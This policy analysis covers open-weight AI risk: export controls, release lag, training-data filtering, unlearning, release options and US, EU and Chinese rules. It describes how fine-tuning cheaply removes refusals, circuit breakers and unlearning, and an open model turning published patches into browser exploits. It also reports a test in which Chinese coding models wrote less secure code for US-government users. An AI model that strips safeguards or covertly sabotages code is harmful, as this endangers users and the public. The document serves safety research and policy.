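A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, or a group of linked ones, that will give a covered company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Covered companies are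 those with headquarters or parent companies in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and certain other places. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

VOA (2026) reports that operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that BIS will decide case by case. The effect will therefore depend on how many licences BIS grants.

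According to Reuters' sources, the rule could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad and expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. One source estimated that its Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027. These estimates come from unnamed people, and both companies are looking for ways around the shortage. Moonshot is seeking capacity in Europe, and Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, a much smaller model that it says matches models with two to three trillion parameters.

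Longer intervals between releases let the gap grow larger, even if every new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last. If a developer's models are five months behind at release, the current model will be 11 months behind just before the next release if the interval is six months, but 17 months behind if it is a year. Other open-weight developers will partly fill the interval with their own releases.

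Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation will first affect updates to existing models, while limits on computing power will mainly affect the large training runs for new flagship models. He expects American models to pull further ahead in the near term. But the shortage of computing power could push Chinese developers to switch to domestic chips, which would make them less vulnerable to American restrictions later. Z.AI and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on the switch.

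Export controls can delay the next dangerous model, but they do little to restrict the use of current ones. The rule can't affect models that people have already downloaded, and someone who runs Kimi K3 on 16 accelerators is far below the 750-chip threshold.

### Withheld weights

The lag also depends on which models' weights developers release. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, and Meta first offered Muse Spark that way too. If more developers keep their best models closed, the measured lag will grow even if their research doesn't slow down.

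The Chinese government could still use models that Chinese developers have not published, so a longer lag between open-weight and closed models is not evidence that China's armed forces or intelligence services have fallen behind.

### Time to prepare

UK AISI calls the lag a preparation time for defenders. A closed model gains a new ability, trusted defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses, and attackers find fewer targets when an open-weight model catches up. The argument is sound, but defenders get less time than the lag suggests. With invented numbers, suppose that the lag is six months, defenders wait two months for access, they need three months to find and fix a flaw, and users take two months to install the update:

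6 − 2 − 3 − 2 = −1 month

Attackers would then have a month in which to exploit the flaw with an open-weight model.

Many defenders never get access to the strongest closed tools. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI limits its strongest defensive features to approved users, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. A hospital outside these programmes still benefits when a participating software company fixes a flaw, but it can't use the restricted tools to search its own network for weaknesses. Giving more organisations access would help, but would also create more opportunities for misuse and distillation.

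Slow updates are another problem, because a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in the code before users receive it as an update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A user only had to click once for the attack to work. If defenders use closed models to find more flaws, they will also publish more fixes for attackers to study, so they will need to deliver updates faster.

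Some weaknesses take longer to fix than any realistic lag between closed and open-weight models. A factory may depend on equipment whose manufacturer no longer provides updates, and replacing it could take years. UK AISI and Epoch AI measured a lag for cyber operations, not for biological weapons work. Even if the biological lag were also half a year, that would usually be enough time to tighten the screening of DNA orders but not to develop a vaccine against a new virus and protect a population with it.

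## Safeguards that stay in the weights, and decisions on release

A developer that plans to publish a model can keep dangerous knowledge out of it during training, try to remove the knowledge afterwards, or withhold the weights. Keeping the knowledge out has given the most durable results so far, at least in biology. A determined attacker can still get around it, so developers also have to decide what to release and when.

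### Why ignorance lasts longer than refusal

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so an attacker can remove the refusals and reach that knowledge with little work. If a model never learned the material, removing its refusals makes it comply, but it still can't give the answer. The attacker then has to find the material and train the model on it, which takes more data, skill and time.

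### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of this idea. The researchers trained several models from scratch with the same design and amount of text, but filtered the text differently for each.

To remove documents related to biological threats from a collection of more than 400 million, the researchers first used a language model to extract specialist terms from 24,453 scientific papers on these threats. This gave them a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. A simple program then searched every document for these terms and kept the roughly 90% that contained fewer than two. A small AI classifier checked the rest and kept those it rated harmless, such as advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

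The researchers also tried a strict filter that skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used the classifier only in the last stage of training, where it roughly halved the number of documents removed.

They tested the models on harmless biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full biology test, so they left out questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

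| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Biology, average | 39.7% | 29.9% | 30.4% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The average score fell from 14.7 points above chance in the unfiltered model to 4.9 with the strict filter, a drop of about two thirds. General ability fell by half a point. The milder filter's higher general score comes mostly from one reading test and probably doesn't mean that filtering improves general ability.

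These models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters each, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. The unfiltered model didn't know much of the biology to begin with, and a larger model might piece together more from the harmless documents that remain after filtering. Casper and colleagues report that filtering appeared ineffective for a leading model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, although developers publish so little about their filters that it is hard to tell why.

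### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of papers the filter had removed. This took about 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, reports in its summary *Deep Ignorance* that the filtered models learned some of the missing biology but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one.

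The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. A small amount of the same fine-tuning brought a circuit-broken model's biology score back to about the level of an unprotected one. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the protection. The filtered models learned no dangerous biology from the same articles, so a business that adapts a filtered model to its own work is unlikely to weaken this safeguard by accident.

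Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but it isn't expensive. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. If renting a chip costs $4 an hour, which is an assumed price, the computing would cost:

17 × 2 × $4 = $136

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the conference version of *Deep Ignorance* that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, but they think good training data would be the main expense. The benchmark's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble than these harmless substitutes. But nobody knows how much dangerous material an attacker would need, and a state laboratory with its own biologists may already have it.

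### When the user supplies the missing information

Filtering training data limits what a model knows, but the model can still use the missing information if it appears in the prompt. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance when given only the questions, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant summary.

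Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the supplied text. Fine-tuning removed that protection too, and no combination the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

This weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model. The test also supplied the correct summary, whereas a real user would have to find it among thousands of papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. The same may be true of models, in which case a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with full access to the web. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

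### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Developers have to filter data before pretraining, so filtering cannot remove a dangerous ability they discover only when the model is finished. Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge.

Most unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge instead of removing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an attack on a model treated with one well-known method, in which fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities. Those examples can't have taught the model the hazardous knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) also warns that a low score right after unlearning may not last. A developer that reports only this score has therefore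 shown very little about what an attacker could recover.

Tamper-resistant training can include simulated attacks on the model's safeguards. Researchers who propose such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples. According to Casper and colleagues, however, even the best last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. The longer-lasting defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

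| Safeguard | Measured durability | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Undone by a few dozen examples | Outside testers |
| A well-known unlearning method | Mostly undone by ten unrelated examples | Outside testers |
| The best tamper-resistant training | Several hundred steps | Outside testers |
| Filtering in *Deep Ignorance* | Still below the unfiltered model after about 10,000 steps | The researchers who built it |

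The teams used different models and attacks, so the table is only a rough ranking. The last row also needs caution, because outsiders have broken other defences in hundreds of steps when those defences were said to withstand thousands. EleutherAI released the models so that others could try to break them. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a way to compare such claims and reports results for nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models.

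Other researchers are trying to build protection in earlier or make it easier to renew. *DETER* (2026) proposes suppressing unwanted abilities during pretraining. Tse and colleagues mention a method that gathers selected abilities into separate modules, which a developer could leave out of the published file, but researchers have so far demonstrated it only at small scale. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents an unlearning method that doesn't survive full fine-tuning but can be applied again afterwards. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers could reapply it, but the method wouldn't protect published weights because an attacker has no reason to do so.

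O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false biology. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' biology scores, perhaps because the false documents still made the models more familiar with the subject.

### What would count as success

Since enough training can undo any of these safeguards, a realistic goal is to make misuse harder. EleutherAI claims only that filtering resists tampering. It hopes this is enough against people who lack good data, but doesn't expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited training on high-quality material.

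How well such a safeguard works depends on who can afford to undo it. Suppose restoring a model's missing biology knowledge costs $50,000. Most individuals couldn't pay that, but a group that did could upload the restored model, and everyone else would get it free. A state programme would probably pay and keep the model to itself. The safeguard would therefore work best against lone novices, and only until somebody shared a restored copy.

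A safeguard that delays misuse by some months could still be valuable if governments used the time to improve the screening of DNA orders. The number of training steps a safeguard withstands is a poor measure of that delay, so it would be more useful for developers to report how much time, money and expertise their testers needed to restore a specified ability.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

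Knowledge of dangerous viruses appears in a fairly small set of specialist documents with distinctive vocabulary, so researchers could find most of it with a list of about 6,000 terms and remove it with little effect on the model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for such precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. For instance, models trained without toxic text have not been consistently harder to corrupt.

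Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw in a browser, a model has to understand how software manages memory, and it needs the same knowledge to write and repair that software. A developer could remove attack manuals and published exploits from the training data, but would have to keep most of the material from which a capable model might work out what was removed. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

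Reinforcement learning can also build the skills later, as Z.AI says it did in GLM-5.3. An attacker could use the same kind of training, since a computer can check whether an exploit works, whereas checking a biological method may take weeks in a laboratory. The training may not succeed, and OpenAI gained little when it tried this on gpt-oss.

Missing information is also easier to replace in hacking than in biology. A hacking agent can look up documentation and published fixes while it works, and it sees the result of each command immediately. In biology, a model can find a paper but can't test the methods described in it.

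### Reduced hacking skills in Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Chinese developers have begun to limit their models' offensive cyber abilities. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These changes came after the Chinese government signaled concern, including by proposing an export ban on some AI attack tools. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, will become strong enough to do real harm.

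The size of the reduction is known only for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and only from Moonshot's own test. On that test, the restrictions doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it still succeeded about four times in five. The difference would matter little to an attacker who can make several attempts. Ding and Anderson give no test scores for Hy4, so it isn't possible to say how much weaker Tencent made it.

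A convincing independent test would compare the restricted model with an unrestricted version on tasks the developer had not seen. The testers would then fine-tune the restricted model on offensive material and measure how quickly the gap closed. If it closed within a few hundred training steps, the restriction would mainly affect people who use the model without modifying it. The testers would also need to check whether the restricted model could still help with defensive work, because Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that understood attacks.

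Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training data is a good balance of cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk. That seems fair. Filtering costs the developer little and may stop some unskilled attackers, but the results so far don't justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

### Ways to release a model

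A developer that is unsure about a model's safety doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Option | What the developer can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the full weights | Offer new versions, but not change existing copies | Mistakes are permanent |
| Offer a service first and publish the weights later | Test, add filters and warn others in the meantime | The protection ends when the weights come out |
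| Publish a smaller version | Keep control of the strongest model | Users can train the smaller one further |
| Give access to vetted users | Choose who may use the model | An approved user who has the weights can leak them |
| Offer a hosted service only | Monitor, filter, ban and withdraw | Users lose privacy and control; jailbreaks and theft remain possible |

Alibaba chose the last option for its latest flagship Qwen model, which it unveiled without releasing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson. This may have commercial as well as security advantages, since people who want to use the model must go through Alibaba. Meta has combined two of the options by publishing Muse Spark Open while keeping the stronger Muse Wonder closed.

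A developer that gives vetted users access on its own servers can see what they do and end their access. If it lets them download the weights instead, security depends on every user protecting the file. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining filtering with vetting on a hosted service. The developer would train the model without sensitive biology and let only trusted scientists connect it to a database containing the missing information.

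Casper and colleagues also describe technical compromises. A developer could publish part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody else could run the whole model alone. But attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part, and the constant exchange of data would slow the model down. A developer could instead publish an encrypted model that runs only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while the largest open-weight models have trillions.

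Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the conditions of release should depend on a model's abilities, so the weights of the most advanced models might go only to verified users for approved purposes. They object that developers currently make these decisions alone, without a shared standard.

### Z.AI's preparations for GLM-5.3

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August shows how a developer can use a delay before publishing a model's weights. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, Z.AI then opened its API to more users, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Some of these researchers work for Z.AI, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct. Ding and Anderson add that Z.AI warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before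 publishing the weights.

The warnings were probably the most useful part of this process, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whatever people later do to the model. But the additional testing took only two weeks, and many organisations need longer to install an update. Z.AI could also only warn about the flaws it had found.

The review did much less to make the model itself hard to misuse, since Irregular and Anthropic later found its safeguards weak. Z.AI may have known about these weaknesses and judged them acceptable. Outsiders can't assess that judgement without knowing which results would have made the company keep the weights private.

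### What a release decision should contain

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, offers a fairly complete method for making release decisions. It is voluntary and covers only open-weight models near the frontier.

A developer should start with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the model and how. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. Publishing the weights gives the model to all four groups. The most capable can also alter it and pass it on to the rest, so planning for the average user isn't enough.

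The developer should then test what these people could turn the model into. The framework calls for testing the model after tampering, including harmful fine-tuning, and for giving auditors full access to the weights. It also calls for new tests whenever the training data, methods, tools or form of release change materially. Few developers seem to do this. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

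The framework also sets lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't add protection later. In a hypothetical example, a company treats a closed model as dangerous if it scores 50% on a test of weapons knowledge, and an open-weight model as dangerous if it scores 40%. Its new model scores 5% with its safeguards in place, because it refuses most of the questions, and 46% after testers remove the refusals and train it further. The company could offer this model as a monitored service but shouldn't publish the weights. If it had tested only the version with safeguards, or used the 50% threshold for both kinds of model, it would have concluded that it could publish them.

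Finally, the developer has to say when it will not publish. The framework sorts models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even from copies that others have altered, and the developer can publish the full weights.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers, or a hosted service while the evaluation continues.
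- In the red zone, the model has crossed a line for an unacceptable harm, and the developer suspends or postpones the release until it has assessed the model again.

These categories are useful, but they leave the hardest judgement to the developer. The framework refers to a companion document for its red lines and gives no figure for how much lower the open-weight thresholds should be. It recommends weighing a model's abilities, likely users and conditions of use together against society's capacity to cope. A developer that wants to release the model could argue that almost any result is tolerable, unless it committed to a threshold before seeing the scores.

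Society's capacity to cope is particularly hard to factor into a decision to release weights publicly, because the developer can't limit the release to countries that are prepared for it. A country with strict DNA screening and well-defended hospitals might withstand a release that would cause serious harm elsewhere. A cautious developer would therefore have to consider the least prepared countries the model is likely to reach.

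The framework also allows lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, which saves effort on models that add little to what attackers already have. But the frontier keeps advancing, and a model that trails it by a year may be more dangerous than any that existed when the developer wrote its rules. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative effect of releases calls for a different threshold. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't suspend access to it, and the only measures left are outside the model, such as fixing software and screening DNA orders.

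## Rules on releasing weights in the United States, the European Union and China

The United States, the European Union and China all allow developers to publish the weights of powerful models. The EU imposes safety duties on developers of the largest models, and some American states require developers to explain how they manage risk. China has proposed export licences for its leading models, but would grant them almost automatically to developers that publish the weights.

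### US federal policy since 2023

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department, by executive order, to study models with public weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of growing risk and be ready to act.

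President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration didn't restrict open weights either. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American open-weight models, partly because models that become global standards have strategic value. The plan leaves release decisions to developers and assigns CAISI to test leading models, including Chinese ones, for national security risks. No federal law requires an open-weight model to pass a safety test before release.

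US export law doesn't fill this gap, because it generally excludes technology that its owner has published. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, but it exempted published weights. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still reduce the risk if they target the right chokepoints, the most obvious of which is the supply of chips.

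In August 2026 the White House listed 15 technologies as critical to national security, but did not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The omission does not directly affect what developers may publish.

The US government has not banned Chinese open-weight models from the commercial market. By mid-October it had not put their developers on the Entity List over distillation either, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). American companies need a licence to supply certain goods and technology to the foreign organisations on this list. Z.AI has been on it since January 2025, but Americans can still download its GLM-5.3 model because the list only restricts what they send to Z.AI.

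### Bans on government use

The main restrictions now under discussion in Washington concern what the government itself uses. A Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek's technology out of federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Zhou describes two broader proposals in Congress:

- The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models made by "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them. It has limited exceptions, including for security research.
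- Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models linked to ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba. It also covers models derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or similar methods.

Both proposals would affect American software companies as well as Chinese developers. Anysphere, for example, built the main model for its coding tool Cursor on one of Moonshot's. Under section 1651 the Defense Department probably couldn't use it.

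On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report supporting such bans. The report compares Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei. After a congressional warning in 2012, small American carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that models will be even harder to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products. They recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

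Bans like these could protect the government from backdoors and from agents that are easy to hijack. The case for them is mostly precautionary, because, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* acknowledges, there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in a model. The bans would do almost nothing to prevent misuse. The committees cite the attacks on South Korean financial companies as an early warning, but an American procurement ban wouldn't have stopped the attacker, who was probably working alone in China.

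None of these proposals was law in early December. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that lawmakers had since agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the final text, but doesn't mention the ban on Chinese models. The FIREWALL Act will lapse unless it passes before a new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, takes over in January.

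### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It has no exemption for open weights. Developers must publish a report on each new covered model by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The state can fine these large developers up to $1 million per violation, but it can't block a release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

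These laws affect American companies far more than the Chinese companies that lead in open-weight models. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026).

Congress could still override the state laws. A House bill called the FRONTIER Act would do so, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a redraft that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would expand the reporting of safety incidents. The bill's Republican co-author had not yet supported the redraft.

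### The dispute over restriction

It is more useful to ask whether a developer should have to assess a model's dangers before releasing its weights, and who should judge the result, than to argue about a ban on release. Much of the argument in 2026 has been about such a ban, though few prominent participants support one.

More than 70 companies signed the July letter against prohibition, which says that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. This is a strong objection to banning models already public, because attackers would keep their copies after law-abiding defenders gave theirs up. The objection is weaker for models whose weights have not been released. Defenders could use these through a monitored service, while attackers would first have to get past the developer's checks or steal the weights.

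Amodei also opposes a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", Business Today reports, and wants risk assessments of all frontier models, open or closed, before release. This would target dangerous models from any country and leave most open-weight models alone. A closed model might pass because of its filters when an equally capable open one would fail, since an attacker can remove the filters from a downloaded copy. Critics can fairly say this would favour companies like Anthropic, but the filters do reduce the risk. A more serious difficulty is that current tests can't establish that a very capable model is safe, so an assessor would need to decide how much uncertainty to accept. American law also can't easily make a developer in Beijing wait for the result.

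The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers restricting open models more dangerous than the models themselves. It argues that concerns about AI and cybersecurity apply to closed models too, and that rules favouring closed models would reduce competition and make it easier for a government to interfere with what people can access. The concern about government power is reasonable, because a licensing office could refuse a model for political reasons. But Cato doesn't address the fact that nobody can withdraw published weights, which is the main difference between open and closed models. It also cites a finding that open models reach more than 90% of closed models' performance, which makes them more useful to attackers as well as to honest users.

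American AI companies want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting it if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have assessed the risks. This would give businesses a dependable alternative to Chinese models. The institute cites a June 2026 test by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the US government.

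This plan would give companies a reason to accept independent evaluation, which American developers can now skip. But a fixed schedule could pressure evaluators to approve a doubtful model. The institute acknowledges that there is only a narrow range in which models would be good enough to beat Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish. American releases would also help users who distrust Chinese models, but attackers could still use the Chinese ones.

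Gomes argues that restricting access would not achieve its aim, partly because fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards on closed models too. If governments restrict access without offering an alternative, he expects users to move to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unofficial tools that nobody can audit. Poorer countries would lose the most. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the accelerators that AI needs, so many governments can't train a leading model and depend on published ones. Gomes prefers controls built into the hardware, such as chips that can prove what they are running.

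His evidence for displacement is mostly about chips and office software. It includes a $160 million smuggling network and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Neither shows what would happen if a developer withheld a new model. Users can't get an unofficial copy of a model that never left the developer's servers, though they could switch to a rival model of similar ability. Hardware controls would also take years to matter, because the chips already in use don't have them.

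Gomes and the July letter are most convincing about models whose equivalents anyone can already download, because restricting one more achieves little. Amodei's proposal makes the most sense for a model that would be the first open one to reach a dangerous level. Withholding it could delay attackers until a competitor caught up, which may give defenders some months to prepare.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

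The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the products that companies build with them. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. If a developer publishes such a model under a free and open-source licence, along with information on its architecture and use, the Act exempts the developer from some of the usual duties. The exemption does not apply if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

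| Duty of the developer | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
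| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Not required | Required |
| Report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Not required | Required |

Exempting open models from the documentation duties makes sense, because anyone can examine a published model directly. But examining a model doesn't prevent its misuse, so open models with systemic risk have the same duties as closed ones. The duty to protect a model from theft loses most of its purpose once the weights are public.

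The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Some models described as open don't qualify for the exemption, whatever their size. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict use by very large products or require separate commercial agreements. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably not qualify, because its licence has such conditions.

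### How the EU can enforce these duties

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and require developers to reduce serious risks. It can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This delay does not apply to Kimi K3 and other models from 2026.

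The Act covers any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Uploading weights to a public library such as Hugging Face normally counts as placing the model on the market. A developer can try to avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU from its licence. In that case, a European company that builds the model into a product may take on the developer's duties.

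A Chinese developer with customers or investors in Europe has reason to cooperate with the Commission, but one with no European business could ignore a fine, which would be hard to collect. The Commission would have more influence over European companies that host the model or sell products based on it. Gomes notes that companies that deploy modified models may also face claims under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

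A private copy is largely out of reach. The Commission can order a recall, but the developer doesn't know who has the file. Someone who alters a copy usually escapes the duties for model developers too. The guidelines generally treat a modifier as a new developer only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens. If the original model had trained on 30 trillion tokens, that would be about:

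305 million ÷ 30 trillion ≈ 0.001%

Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot because the changes that remove safeguards fall far below the threshold. A lower threshold would cover thousands of hobbyists and businesses that fine-tune models for harmless purposes, and criminals still wouldn't register. The EU's best chance to reduce misuse is therefore before the developer releases the weights, when it can still test the model after tampering and decide not to publish it.

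### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement 48, 2026) includes 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of six of these and require licences for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

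A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, specialised skills, number of users' requests or training efficiency.

Core technology includes the weights, source code, architecture and training methods. A separate entry would ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and require licences for those trained on less sensitive "important data", with some exceptions.

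The draft would also ban exports of AI tools that write malicious code and change it to evade detection, if the tools meet set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools that help find software vulnerabilities would need a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also lists a proposed ban on exporting techniques for making pathogens more dangerous.

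Because the catalogue is still a draft, the licences and new bans don't apply yet. But since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and they must judge for themselves whether an export is covered. ChinaTalk says the ministries had never introduced registration alongside a draft, and suggests they want better data for deciding what to license.

The public comment period closed on 15 November, and a few days later Akin still described the catalogue as a proposal. The ministries do not appear to have published a final version since.

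### An easier route for open weights

The requirements would depend on how a developer offers its model abroad. The table covers models that would need a licence. It is based on the ministry's answers to journalists, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), and on Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis.

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | No export licence |
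| As a lightweight version on their own device | No export licence |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed; may be automatic |
| As weights given to one foreign customer | Licence needed |
| As weights published for everyone | Licence needed; automatic |
| As weights that are already public | No export licence |

The ministry says automatic licences will be available almost as soon as a company applies. A developer could therefore face closer scrutiny for giving a model's weights to one known foreign customer than for publishing them, even though publication creates a far greater risk of misuse.

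This makes more sense if the rules on large models are mainly meant to protect Chinese technology and track where it goes. ChinaTalk classifies the controls on leading models this way, and the controls on cyber tools as mainly protecting state security. Chinese leaders don't separate the two aims so clearly, and President Xi said in 2020 that intellectual property protection bears on national security. The ministry also says it wants to keep dangerous AI away from "non-state actors", but its example is malicious code, not general-purpose models.

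The ban on attack tools is the part of the draft most clearly aimed at misuse. It may not cover a general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3, which can write exploits but was not built for that purpose. It also exempts technology that is already public, which would presumably include the copies of ARTEX still in circulation. The ban could still discourage Chinese developers from publishing new attack tools.

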